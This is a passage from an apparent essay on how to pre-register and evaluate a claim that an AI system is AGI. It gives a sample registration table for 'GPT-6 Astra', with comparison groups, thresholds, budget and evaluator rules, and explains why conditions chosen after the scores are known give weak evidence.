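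Future harnesses are harder to specify, because nobody can list features that don't exist yet. In March, ARC Prize could hardly have specified how to treat the way Astra would later preserve its hidden reasoning. A general rule can cover such cases. For example, the developer may use any feature that it sells to all customers and didn't build for the test, within a fixed budget. The evaluator then has to decide why the developer built a feature, and the developer knows far more about that. Running the test again with a standard harness provides a check but roughly doubles the cost.

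The last obstacle is that nobody has the authority to certify AGI. A claimant and a critic can agree to be bound by a test if they sign the same conditions and accept the same evaluator, as Marcus and Brundage did, but other people can still reject the verdict. A company that can make headlines without a test also has little reason to sign, unless an investor or customer requires it. The Microsoft agreement provided such a reason because money depended on the answer.

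### A sample registration

The registration below is an illustration written after Astra's results were public. It uses the procedures described in earlier sections.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6 Astra, as sold to customers, is AGI |
| System | One dated version, at high reasoning effort, with the memory and context features that all customers get |
| Definition | A system with the breadth of ability of ordinary adults, including learning at work and remembering what it learned |
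| Comparison group | A representative sample of 500 adults with at least an upper secondary education, and skilled professionals for the long tasks |
| Tests | The six conditions in the next table, on items that OpenAI has never had |
| Met | The lower end of the 95% interval reaches the threshold |
| Not met | The whole 99.5% interval lies below the threshold |
| Undecided | Any other result, or no result |
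| Budget | $50,000 per run at retail prices; unfinished items count as failures |
| Cheating | Exploiting a bug or using a forbidden method counts as a failure; the evaluator publishes the number of cases |
| Evaluator | Two organisations whose payment doesn't depend on the result; OpenAI can't block publication, which follows within 30 days |
| Amendments | Public, dated and with reasons; after the first run, the evaluator reports results under the old and new rules |
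| Refuting result | "Not met" on any one condition |
| Supporting result | "Met" on all six; critics who signed then accept the claim under this definition |

The conditions compare the system with people wherever possible, so that the test doesn't demand more of a machine than of an educated adult.

| Condition | Threshold for the lower bound | Astra, judged after the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mental faculties, 300 questions each | The 14th percentile of the comparison group on every faculty | Unmeasured |
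| Unfamiliar games, 55 of them | A score of 70% | Met: 99.9%, with a lower bound of about 93% |
| Replication of the games test by the second evaluator, on new games | A score of 70% | Unmeasured |
| Learning over ten repeats of a 40-task stream | A gain over a memory-wiped copy at most 5 points below that of human learners | Unmeasured |
| Memory in a new session, after a week and 5 million tokens of other work | A share retained at most 5 points below that of people | Unmeasured |
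| Long tasks in five fields, such as programming, accounting and teaching | A 50% horizon of eight hours in every field, or the professionals' own horizon if it is shorter | Unmeasured |

The overall verdict is "undecided", with one condition met and five unmeasured.

The 14th-percentile threshold comes from the earlier calculation that about half of the sample would clear it on all ten faculties if the faculties are moderately correlated. The 5-point margins follow medical trials that test whether a new drug is nearly as good as an old one, in which researchers register in advance how much worse the new drug may be. The 70% threshold for games is slightly above 67%, the highest average that first-time players could have reached on five public games.

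Related results exist for some of the gaps, but none of them meets the conditions. Astra won 19 of 21 games on DiG-bench, which gives a lower bound of about 71%, just above the threshold for replication, but those games were public and the condition requires unseen ones. For learning, Epoch AI tested AI agents on the card game *Earthborne Rangers* and saw no evidence that their ability to learn on the fly had improved over the period it studied. That result describes a trend, but the condition requires a comparison with human learners.

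The games condition, the only one rated "met", shows why conditions registered after the scores are known provide weak evidence. If the registration had specified the Standard harness, Astra's 54.8% at high effort would have made the condition "undecided". With the Standard harness and a threshold of 90%, the condition would have been "not met", which would refute the whole claim. All three versions are defensible, so anyone who knows the scores can choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

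The five unmeasured conditions don't have this problem yet. An evaluator could still fully pre-register them by publishing them before running any tests. OpenAI may have run similar tests privately, so the test items would have to be new.
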